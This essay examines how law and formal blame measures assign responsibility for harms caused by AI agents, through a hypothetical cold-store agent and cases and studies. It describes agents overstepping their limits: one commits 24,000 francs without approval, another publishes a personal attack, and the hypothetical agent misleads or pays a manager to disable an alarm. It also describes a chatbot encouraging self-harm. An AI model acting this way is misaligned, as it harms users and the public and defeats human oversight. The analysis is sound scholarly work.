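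| Description of the harm | Probability with the advice | Without it | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company loses some stock | 0.248 | 0.204 | 0.044 |
| Stock spoils because nobody notices the freezer warming | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| Stock spoils because nobody notices the freezer warming after a lorry hits a power line | 0.00012 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

Under the first description, the harm is easy to foresee, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the advice. It would also cover a box that the manager crushes on the way to the panel. Under the third, the harm is expected to occur on about one night in 8,300, and the agent's developer could reasonably say that nobody would have predicted it. But every power failure has some cause, so if the developer is allowed to describe each loss by its own cause, every loss may look unforeseeable, even though stock spoils on 60 nights in 1,000.

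Splitting the harm by what caused the power failure doesn't reduce the total risk, because the increases for lorries, storms, blown fuses and everything else still add up to 0.055. The advice also multiplies the probability by 12 in both the second and third rows, because the lorry affects only why the power failed. Adding a detail like this can make a harm sound remote, but it doesn't make the advice any less dangerous.

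Section 29 supports the second description. People keep a freezer alarm on so that they notice if the freezer warms up for any reason. But people can disagree about why an act was careless. Suppose the medicine loses its strength without visibly spoiling, and a patient who receives it dies. An accountant might say the alarm was there to protect valuable stock, which would put the death outside the risk that made the act careless, while a pharmacist would say it was there to protect patients. A company could reduce such disputes by recording what each safeguard is for before it lets an agent give advice about it.

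### Degrees of blame

A court has to decide whether a harm was foreseeable, but probabilities allow finer distinctions. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, first define a degree of responsibility for an outcome that has already happened. If an act is not a cause of the outcome, its degree is 0. Otherwise it is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the act. An act that passes the but-for test has $k=0$, so its degree is 1.

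The *degree of blame* is the degree of responsibility that one would expect before acting:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_{(M,u)}\Pr(M,u)\,\text{dr}(M,u)$$

Each pair $(M,u)$ is a causal model together with its background conditions, $\Pr(M,u)$ is its probability before the act, and $\text{dr}(M,u)$ is the act's degree of responsibility if that pair is the true one. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

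In the cold store, the advice makes the difference with probability 0.055, assuming, as before, that it never makes the manager less likely to silence the alarm. Its degree of responsibility is 1 if it makes the difference and 0 otherwise, so its degree of blame for the spoiled medicine is 0.055.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead compare the act with its alternatives. For an act $a$, an alternative $a'$ and a bad outcome $\varphi$, they calculate the rise in probability

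$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}=\max\big(0,\ \Pr(\varphi\mid \text{do } a)-\Pr(\varphi\mid \text{do } a')\big).$$

They then reduce the result if the alternative would have been costly. If $c(a)$ is the expected cost of act $a$, the blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ is

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}\cdot\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}.$$

The number $N$ must be larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger $N$ makes cost matter less. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include cost to handle cases where Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. By doing nothing, Bob raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him.

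$\delta$ is also 0.055 when the agent's advice is compared with saying nothing. Suppose that false alarms would have cost the company 300 that night if the agent had said nothing, and that $N$ is 1,000. The blameworthiness is then $0.055\times0.7=0.0385$. If $N$ were 10,000, it would be about 0.053. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective.

Besides saying nothing, the agent could have sent the alarm to the manager's phone, which would have reduced the probability of spoiled medicine to 0 at a cost of 200. With $N$ at 1,000, the blameworthiness relative to this alternative is $0.06\times0.8=0.048$. This is the higher figure, so it is the one used. An impact measure with an inaction baseline would leave out this alternative, because it compares the advice only with doing nothing. The result of the blameworthiness formula, however, depends on which alternatives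 somebody thought to list.

The two definitions give different results when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a technician is certain to unplug the siren. The medicine then spoils whenever the power fails, with or without the advice, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is 0. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the advice still has a degree of responsibility of one half when it persuades the manager and the power fails, because changing only the technician's act would make the outcome depend on the advice. The degree of blame is then 0.0275. A designer who wants the agent to reduce harm might prefer the first result, but a court might find it odd to excuse the agent because somebody else was careless too.

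Under either definition, the degree of blame is the same whether or not the power fails that night. Lawyers judge negligence similarly. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, because they exposed other people to the same dangers, but they owe very different damages.

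### Whose probabilities count

The formulas require probabilities, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue against taking these from the agent's own beliefs. They give two examples of sincere beliefs that should not reduce blame. A driver who has had several beers may believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings may believe that it is safe for a patient with a heart condition.

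The same problem arises with an AI agent. If the agent in the cold store thinks the power fails on one night in 1,000 instead of one in 10, it will calculate a rise of 0.00055 and an added loss of 55 instead of 5,500. A penalty based on its own estimate would be a hundredth of the right size. It would also reward the agent for underestimating risks, and so give it a reason not to look for them.

Chockler and Halpern note that degree of blame can be calculated from the agent's actual beliefs before acting, the beliefs it should have had then, or its beliefs after the event, and that different legal theories have treated each as relevant. For the overconfident agent in the cold store, these give degrees of blame of 0.00055, 0.055 and about 0.92. The last figure is the probability of necessity calculated earlier. It is suitable for working out whether the advice caused the loss, but not whether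 the advice was careless, because it depends on knowing that the medicine spoiled. According to Abungu, courts try to avoid this kind of hindsight by considering what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

Judging whether someone should have known about a consequence requires a standard that doesn't depend on what they actually knew. For humans, that standard is what a reasonable person would have known. A similar standard for AI agents would first have to specify what information an agent should look for. A night manager might be excused for not reading a log of power failures in the company's files, but an agent that could read it in a few seconds probably shouldn't be. Since an agent could always search more files, the standard would also have to account for the time and resources that searching takes.

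The standard would also have to specify how well the agent should reason from what it finds. Herbosch notes that human performance is a common benchmark for AI systems, but that matching it may no longer be enough as the systems improve. An agent that worked out that a lorry was about to hit the power line shouldn't escape blame just because a reasonable agent wouldn't have worked it out. The agent should therefore answer for what the standard requires it to foresee and for anything else it actually foresaw. The drawback is that a better forecaster answers for more, and in the extreme case it could be held answerable for rain in Dhaka because it opened a window.

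Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) propose one such standard in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. It applies to systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. They assume the AI should always consider whether asking for help would reduce the risk of a bad outcome. If it makes a mistake without asking, they hold both the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism responsible, even if the person it could have asked would have made the same mistake. By this standard, an agent that didn't consult an engineer about the alarm would be responsible for the spoiled medicine even if the engineer would have approved the advice.

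That result is hard to accept as a rule about who pays for a loss, because consulting the engineer would have changed nothing. It makes more sense in training, where the aim is to teach the agent to ask, because asking will help in other cases. The proposal is also hard on the human reviewer, who is responsible for any mistake in a referred case, even one they would have made without the AI.

### The dispute over AI developers

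Since a court can't order an AI agent to pay, it has to ask what a reasonable developer or deployer would have foreseen. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that companies often claim they cannot know how their algorithm reached a harmful decision. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, as summarised by Abungu, asks how a reasonable person could be expected to foresee what a system will do if its builders can't.

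Herbosch replies that negligence requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable. Everyone knows that AI systems make mistakes, and it is usually clear what a mistake could lead to. A self-driving car may crash, and a system that reads medical scans may miss a tumour. Herbosch makes this argument mainly about deployers, who can foresee harmful output when they decide to rely on a system. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to use the system for that job with that much supervision. In the cold store case, it would ask whether the company should have let an agent give unchecked advice about safety equipment.

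In reply, Herbosch assumes that AI systems are limited to specific tasks, and concedes that the harms of a more general system might be unpredictable even in kind. This assumption no longer fits many agents. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes foundation models, the general-purpose models behind the leading systems, as among the most versatile technologies ever made. The same model can write software, do research and answer customers. The deployer of an agent in a freezer store can still list what might go wrong there, but the developer of the model would need a category of harm so broad, to cover every use, that it would exclude very little.

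In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil recommends that courts use a "capacious" idea of foreseeability when deciding how far liability extends. Abungu explains this as holding developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil also considers treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then be strictly liable, so an injured person wouldn't need to prove carelessness.

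Abungu argues that developers in particular should bear the risk of surprises, and shouldn't escape liability because of an unpredictability that they engineered. In this account, AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because of "abstraction choices", which are decisions about what to leave out when defining an engineering problem. An engineer can define a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee, without considering where the beans come from. Similarly, AI developers aim for accuracy and leave out the requirement that anyone be able to explain the result, though they could have used decision trees or explicit rules, which are easier to understand but less capable. They also choose to specify a reward and let the system find its own way of earning it.

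Abungu considers three objections. The first is that nobody chose the opacity, because it comes from the complexity of the systems and the limits of what designers can know. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on research into how their models work. The third is that the whole industry builds systems this way, which suggests that it is reasonable. Abungu answers that failing to design differently despite known risks is also a choice, that companies still treat understanding their models as less important than performance, and that courts have sometimes found an entire industry's normal practice careless.

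The cases support the last answer well, but the first is less convincing. No decision tree could do the work of a modern AI agent, and Abungu accepts that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from the benefits. The developer's choice is therefore often whether to release such an agent for a particular job. That is a good reason to make developers pay for unexpected harm, but it is close to an argument for strict liability and does little to show what they could have foreseen.

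Abungu's proposal is more modest than the argument for it. Most American states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty of care, and some, such as New York, examine the facts of the particular case at that stage. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer might get the claim dismissed by arguing that nobody could have predicted this scheduling error. Abungu would have the judge ask only whether the case involves a personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent. If it does, the developer had a duty of care, and a jury would decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

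In the cold store example, the proposal would help a patient injured by weakened medicine but not a company that lost its stock, because it covers only personal injury. It also leaves the problem of description to the jury. According to Abungu, a claim can still fail at the later stage if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. Abungu thinks juries treat both sides fairly there, whereas Weil would change the rule at that stage too.

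The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that making people liable for harms they can't foresee won't make them more careful. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability later, that compensating victims is worthwhile in itself, and that developers might respond by building more transparent systems.

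Ramakrishnan defends a modified form of negligence as the main basis for liability. Strict liability would make developers pay for harms even when they had taken reasonable care, although many of the benefits of their models go to other people. Negligence takes those benefits into account and is flexible enough for models with so many uses. Because carelessness can be hard to prove, Ramakrishnan proposes a *malfunction doctrine*. If a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the claim should reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The injured person wouldn't have to show which design decision was at fault or that anyone could have predicted the behaviour.

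Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. This is especially worrying because society relies heavily on those developers to discover the risks. A standard based on what a developer should have known reduces the problem only if an outsider can tell what an investigation would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts can't solve this alone, and that government bodies or neutral experts need to check developers' safety work in advance. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) rejects an earlier argument by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that tort law should mostly fill gaps until such regulation exists.

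A broad idea of foreseeability also makes it harder to decide who should pay how much. The developer and the company could both foresee that an agent told to cut costs might give unsafe advice, and the manager could foresee what might happen to a freezer without an alarm. According to Herbosch, developers should build reliable systems and warn about their limits, while deployers should choose a suitable system and supervise it. These duties help identify who was careless, but they don't determine how to divide the loss if everyone was.

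The formal measures have the same gap. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each has good reason to expect the others to overfish, each has a low degree of blameworthiness, because one person's restraint would probably not have saved the fish. The group, considered as a single agent, has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

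## Consequences that pass through another person's choice

The agent in the cold-store case doesn't touch the alarm itself, so its advice endangers the medicine only if the manager decides to follow it. Anyone could have foreseen that decision, so the agent would be answerable if foreseeability were the only test. But people often think that an adult who makes a bad choice, rather than whoever merely gave them the opportunity, should answer for the result.

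Lawyers call an event or choice an *intervening cause* if it comes after the act and helps produce the harm. The manager's decision and the power failure are both intervening causes. A *superseding cause* is an intervening cause that the law treats as ending the earlier actor's liability.

### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of when another person's choice stops an earlier act from counting as the cause of a harm, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They studied how people ordinarily talk about causes, because they thought judges relied on the same principles. In one of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If a light breeze then spreads the flames to a forest, the person who threw the cigarette caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying out and a stranger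 deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

The but-for test can't explain this difference, because the forest would have survived without the cigarette in both cases. Hart and Honoré explain it with the principle that a free, deliberate and informed later act ends the earlier actor's causal responsibility. In the strict form of the principle, the later person must also intend the harm. Hart and Honoré held that an extraordinary coincidence also ends the earlier actor's causal responsibility.

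Most of the exceptions concern acts that are not fully free or informed. If the stranger thought the petrol was water, the person who threw the cigarette still caused the fire. The same is true if the stranger acted under a threat, in an emergency or out of duty.

A further exception applies when the earlier actor had a duty to guard against the intervention. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely and knowingly, but the decorator still had to pay because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

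Hart and Honoré dealt with persuasion separately. Someone who advises or bribes another person to do harm gives that person a reason, which the person is free to reject. They thought this differed from the relation between a cigarette and the fire it starts, but that the persuader could still be responsible for *inducing* the act. Without this separate ground, someone who hired an arsonist would escape responsibility because the arsonist acted freely.

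Some older writers took a stricter view, including Joseph Beale, an American law professor. He thought that if a careless person let explosives out of their control, and an adult got hold of them before a child did, the careless person was not the proximate cause of anything the child did. In *Proximate Cause Explained*, Knobe and Shapiro (2021) describe a court that adopted Beale's test but still held a gun seller responsible on very similar facts. They think the court reached the right result, although it did not follow from the test as Beale had applied it.

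### Interventions the first actor should have expected

Modern courts are less willing to let a later choice end liability. In *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), Chapman's careless driving caused a collision that threw him unconscious onto the road. Another careless driver, Hearse, then ran over and killed a doctor who had stopped to help him. The High Court of Australia rejected Chapman's argument that Hearse's carelessness had broken the chain of causation. It was foreseeable that passing traffic might hit someone who came to help, so Chapman had to contribute a quarter of the damages.

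Hart and Honoré could accept this result, because Hearse did not intend to hit anyone. Deliberate interventions are harder for them. In *McCarthy v Wellington City* (1966), boys stole detonators that a New Zealand council had not stored securely, and one of the detonators later injured a child. The theft was deliberate, but the council was liable because it should have expected children to take detonators and play with them.

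In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers had taken young offenders to work on an island in an English harbour. The officers allegedly went to bed and left them unsupervised. Seven escaped, took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe a duty of care to the owners of the damaged yacht. Lord Reid thought that a person was answerable for someone else's later deliberate act only if that act was very likely, and not merely foreseeable. Other judges set a lower standard.

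The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* explains these results in terms of risk. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes that misconduct possible. When an independent act or a force of nature also helped cause the harm, section 34 sets the same limit as section 29, so the harm must still result from a risk that made the conduct wrongful.

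Suppose someone lends a car to a drunk friend, who crashes it into a pedestrian. Lending the car was careless because the friend might drive badly, so the friend's bad driving doesn't excuse the lender. If the friend instead uses the car to run over a rival on purpose, the lender has a much better defence, because the risk of murder was not what made the loan careless.

*Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) describes a Georgia case that applies similar reasoning to software. Snapchat offered a "Speed Filter" that let people record and share how fast they were travelling. In 2015, Christal McGee was using it at 107 miles an hour when she hit another car and severely injured its driver, Wentworth Maynard. She had apparently told her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 so she could post it. The trial court dismissed Maynard's claim against Snapchat, partly because McGee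 had driven criminally and ignored a warning not to use the app while driving. The Georgia Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the question was whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen an appreciable risk of some harm from the design, and that a jury should decide it.

The pop-up warning can count against Snapchat on foreseeability, because a company that tells people not to do something has probably considered that they might. Snapchat could still cite the warning as proof that McGee knew better.

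Courts do not always hold a party liable for harm it could have foreseen. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's contractors burst a water main, which undermined a house. Squatters moved into the empty house and damaged it. The English Court of Appeal refused to make the council pay for the squatters' damage, and its three judges gave different reasons. In a Texas case from Abrams, a defective pump caught fire, and two hours later an employee slipped on a pipe rack still wet from the firefighting. She and her supervisor had taken a shortcut over the rack instead of the safer route. The court held that the pump's defect was too remote from her fall.

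According to CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, a third party's act breaks the chain of causation if it is deliberate, or so unreasonable that it eclipses the original carelessness. *Stansbie* and *Dorset Yacht* are exceptions to the rule about deliberate acts. The guide adds that a natural event may break the chain if it is overwhelming and unforeseeable. The power failure in the cold store is neither, since it happens on one night in ten and is what the alarm was for.

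### Tracing back from the injury

Abrams defends an older view, expressed in Francis Bacon's maxim that the law looks to the proximate cause and not the remote one. On this view, calling a cause "proximate" compares it with another cause on the same path. If one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab someone, the first person's influence runs through the second, so the second is the more proximate cause of the injury.

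A court should start at the injury and work back from the closest causes only until it has assigned enough liability for the injured person to obtain full redress. Earlier actors then escape liability because closer ones already bear the responsibility, not because their connection to the injury is too weak. Proximate cause is therefore mainly a defence in which a defendant points to someone or something closer to the harm.

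This fits the magician's box better than discounting responsibility at each link does. Millions of mechanisms lie between the button and the death, but none of them can bear responsibility, so the search goes straight back to the person who pressed the button. In the cold store, an ordinary power failure can't bear responsibility either, so the search moves to the manager. Whether it continues to the agent's developer depends on what counts as a reason to continue. If an employee's inability to pay 100,000 counts as one, the answer may depend more on the manager's bank balance than on anything the manager or the agent did.

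Abrams maintains that proximate causation is a causal relation. But according to Open Casebook, the *Restatement* treats the term as a misnomer, because the question is whether the defendant should be held responsible, and the liable party is often not the one closest to the harm.

The Supreme Court of Canada recently took the drafters' side in *Hemmings v. Padmore* (2026). A woman had suffered severe brain damage from complications of anaesthesia during an emergency caesarean. *Split SCC* (Mach, 2026) reports that the anaesthetist had to pay $12 million. The court declined to also hold liable the obstetrician who had treated her for most of the pregnancy. The majority thought his wrongful conduct was not sufficiently connected to her injuries, but three other judges would have held him liable.

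Plaxton (2026), in *The dustbin of history?*, notes that all the judges nevertheless agreed to stop using the term "legal causation". They prefer "remoteness", which Justices Rowe and O'Bonsawin call a normative inquiry, because only factual causation is strictly causal. Plaxton adds that the two questions have nearly merged in Canadian criminal law, since for most offences the tests for an intervening act tend to confirm what the but-for test has already shown.

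The disagreement with Abrams is narrower than it first appears. It can be a causal fact that one cause is closer to an injury than another. But the judges in *Hemmings* disagreed about how far back liability should reach, not about the order of events, and Abrams's method also requires a judgment about when there is reason to go further back.

### Four versions of the manager

How free and informed the manager's act is depends on how the agent gets the manager to do it. In each version, the manager silences the alarm with probability 0.05 if the agent does nothing, and the power fails with probability 0.1, as before.

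- Informed: the agent recommends silence but explains that nobody will notice if the power fails, and how often that happens.
- Misled: the agent wrongly tells the manager that a second alarm will ring in an engineer's office.
- Ordered: the company has told its night staff to follow the agent's instructions or lose their jobs, and the agent instructs the manager to silence the alarm.
- Paid: the agent controls a small budget and offers the manager 50 to do it.

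| Version | Chance the manager silences the alarm | Added expected loss | Hart and Honoré's principle | Risk rule (section 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.20 | 1,500 | Unclear | Liability remains if the advice was careless |
| Misled | 0.90 | 8,500 | Chain unbroken | Liability remains |
| Ordered | 0.95 | 9,000 | Chain probably unbroken | Liability remains |
| Paid | 0.80 | 7,500 | Responsible only for inducing the act | Liability remains |

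The informed manager chooses freely and knows the danger, but doesn't want the medicine to spoil, so the strict form of Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't apply. Someone who held a looser version would say the manager took the risk and should answer for it. Under the risk rule, the advice may still have been careless. The agent could have recommended sending the alarm to the manager's phone for 200 a night. Recommending silence instead meant an expected loss of 2,000, even with the explanation.

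In this example, the explanation mainly makes the manager less likely to agree. It would matter more if the manager owned the medicine, because people can usually accept risks to their own property. Here the medicine belongs to the company, and patients depend on it.

If the manager has a grudge and silences the alarm to ruin the stock, using the advice as cover, the agent is probably not answerable under either test. The manager intends the harm, and the risk of sabotage is not what made the advice careless.

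A misled manager is like the stranger who thinks the petrol is water. A manager who will lose their job by refusing is under pressure, although less than someone facing violence. Hart and Honoré's principle does not specify how much pressure makes an act unfree. When the manager is under this pressure, the company is also at fault, because it removed the manager's ability to refuse, and a refusal might have caught the mistake.

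The tests differ most clearly when the agent pays the manager to silence the alarm. The manager still acts freely, so the principle about free acts makes only the manager answerable, even though the payment added five times as much expected loss as the informed advice. Hart and Honoré need their separate ground of inducement to hold the agent answerable too. The risk rule needs no separate ground, because the danger of paying someone to silence an alarm is that they will do it. The agent's aim may also matter, but that is a question about intention.

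The outcome in court would also depend on who sued. If the company sued the developer over its lost stock, the court would normally treat the manager's carelessness as the company's own, because the manager is its employee. That would usually reduce the award rather than defeat the claim. A patient who received weakened medicine could sue without having the award reduced for the manager's carelessness.

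### Guidance that counts facilitated harm for less

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The January 2026 text makes two comparisons that resemble Hart and Honoré's principle. It treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that a model facilitates and that occur "via the free actions of a third party". It also treats harms from something the model does unasked as generally worse than harms from following instructions.

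They illustrate both with human examples. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to someone who later commits a burglary. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. They add that all four may have behaved wrongly.

A harm counts for less, but still counts, when it comes about through a third party's free choice. In weighing a harm, Askell and colleagues consider its probability and severity, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how much difference the model's help makes, and whether the model is the proximate cause. They add that being a distal cause of harm is still not good. They do not rank these factors or say how much a third party's choice reduces the weight of a harm.

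In the cold store case, these comparisons support opposite conclusions. The company asked for lower costs, not a silent alarm, so the recommendation was the agent's own choice, which calls for a higher standard. The harm also passes through the manager, which calls for a lower one. But the manager is a poor match for the burglar in the locksmith example, because the burglar uses the lesson for their own purpose, while the manager does what the agent recommends. Holding the first party less answerable seems easier to justify when the later person brings a new purpose than when they carry out the first party's plan.

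Another part of the guidance limits the discount in practice. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different users behind a message and choosing the best response to all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. As with the manager's 1,000 nights, the agent considers how often a choice would be made instead of treating it as one person's free choice. By contrast, a penalty that left out human reactions would count the harm from the agent's advice as zero.

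The guidance also shifts at least part of the responsibility for harm onto a user who gives false context to obtain help. The model has behaved reasonably if it acted on a sensible reading of what it knew. This is Hart and Honoré's exception for mistakes, with the AI as the stranger who thinks the petrol is water.

### When the AI's act comes between people and the harm

The intervening choice can also be the AI agent's. A person gives the agent a task, the agent chooses a harmful way to do it, and the person or the developer then argues that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation. If courts accepted this argument, developers could reduce their liability by making their systems more autonomous.

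Hart and Honoré wrote about human acts, and applying their principle to an AI system would require a court to decide whether the system acts freely. California avoided that question with AB 316. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the law prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The defendant isn't automatically liable and can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault.

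The risk rule leads to a similar result without a special law. If releasing an agent was careless because it might take harmful steps on its own, those steps are the risk that made the release careless. Under Abrams's method, a court would find that the agent was closest to the injury. But an agent with no money can't provide redress, so the court would have to look further back for someone who can.

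The problem extends beyond agents that carry out tasks. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Odhiambo on the Automaton as Intervening Cause* (2026) describes defamation cases in which a media organisation publishes a harmful statement and an independent platform's algorithm determines who sees it. Kelly-Brown Ochieng Odhiambo sees this as a fundamental problem of causation, because defamation law has largely assumed that whoever communicates a statement also determines its audience.

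Once autonomy is ruled out as an excuse, courts still have to decide which of several people should pay. Yao proposes that they decide by asking how the harmful step relates to what the human had planned. This draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans, though Yao doesn't claim that AI systems share plans with people. Courts would use a log of the interaction to answer four questions: whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

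Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he couldn't pay it, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, but he had neither chosen nor approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent could make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation, the developer or deployer may be liable. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given it general authority to pay.

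Yao compares a human who acts on an AI's advice to a professional who relies on a consultant. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed. If an interface presents invented cases as real, with no sources or sign of uncertainty, its developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the interface displays a warning to check citations and users don't check them, the users are mainly at fault.

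The cold-store advice belongs in this category. The manager would have a good defence if the agent had told them, without expressing doubt, about a second alarm that didn't exist, but not if they had ignored a clear instruction to check with an engineer.

Yao assigns liability differently when an agent abandons the user's goal. In a scenario based on lawsuits against Character.AI, a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to harm themselves, though nobody asked it to. Yao compares this to an employee on a "frolic", who has left the job to pursue their own purposes and whose employer is no longer liable for their actions. The user is likewise no longer liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Existing product law still covers an ordinary tool whose user controls every step.

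One incident can involve several of these relationships. In February 2026, a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had authorised it to find bugs, respond to activity and write a blog, but had not reviewed the post. Yao would examine the delegation, the writing and the publication separately. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer might be mainly liable if the system could publish damaging claims without review.

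These comparisons help show when a user should stop answering for an agent, but they are less useful for showing that the developer should answer instead. When a human contractor uses a dangerous method or an employee goes on a frolic, the contractor or employee pays. An AI agent can't pay, so Yao has to use product liability to hold the developer responsible. When the instruction was as broad as "cut costs", it may also be hard to tell from a log whether the agent pursued the goal by unauthorised means or abandoned it.

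Yao's proposed standard for developers depends less on these analogies. A "Reasonable Agent" would ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain its advice is and where it came from, check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody could secretly alter. Courts could count missing records against whoever controlled them. A user who chose an autonomous mode after a specific warning would bear more of the fault, but a general permission to act alone wouldn't cover every action. In the cold store, an agent that could silence the alarm would have to get confirmation first. When the agent only gives advice, the manager makes the final decision, so telling the manager what could go wrong matters more.

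### How people judge an AI and its user

Hart and Honoré based their principles on ordinary judgments about causes, which jurors also bring to court. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people make such judgments about AI systems. They gave British and American participants a short story in which an AI hacks bank accounts and causes financial losses, and asked them to rate each party from 0 to 100.

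In the first study, 50 people read that a user told the AI to make money and that the AI chose hacking as the means. They rated the AI at 80.4 as a cause and the user at 42.2. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses, at 67.9 compared with 38.1 for the user.

The second study, with 159 people, varied who chose the goal and the means. These were the average ratings:

| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | AI's blame | User's blame |
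|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants saw the user as the main cause, even though the AI acted later and carried it out. In earlier research with two humans, people usually saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI had too little autonomy to depart from its instructions.

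But the first two versions differ in more than the AI's autonomy, because the user orders a crime in the first and makes an innocent request in the second. From the second version to the third, the AI's autonomy increases while the user remains innocent, and the ratings of cause did not change significantly. The results therefore fit a simpler explanation, that people see whoever chose the crime as its cause.

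A third study, with 160 participants, swapped the roles so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado compared the participants' ratings with those from the second study. The table shows how strongly people rated a human and an AI as a cause when each had the same role.

| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to make money by hacking | 82.0 | 56.3 |
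| Hacks after that instruction | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Tells the other only to make money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chooses to hack in order to make it | 92.7 | 79.5 |

The human received a higher rating than the AI in every role. Choosing the crime mattered here too, since an AI that chose to hack was rated much higher than a human who had only asked for money.

The fourth study, also with 160 recruits, added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and left the system unsupervised. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause in both versions, with no significant difference between them. The developer's presence hardly changed the ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user, especially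 in the second version, where the user's carelessness might have been expected to raise them.

In a fifth study, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado think people may have spread responsibility across the extra parts, even though the instructions didn't require the ratings to add up to a fixed total.

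These studies can help lawyers predict how jurors might react, and they give developers reason to expect that people will blame them for a system's autonomous acts. They are also evidence against any claim that ordinary people think an AI's decision clears everyone behind it of blame. But all five studies used versions of one invented crime, and they measured what people said about it rather than what they would decide after hearing evidence.

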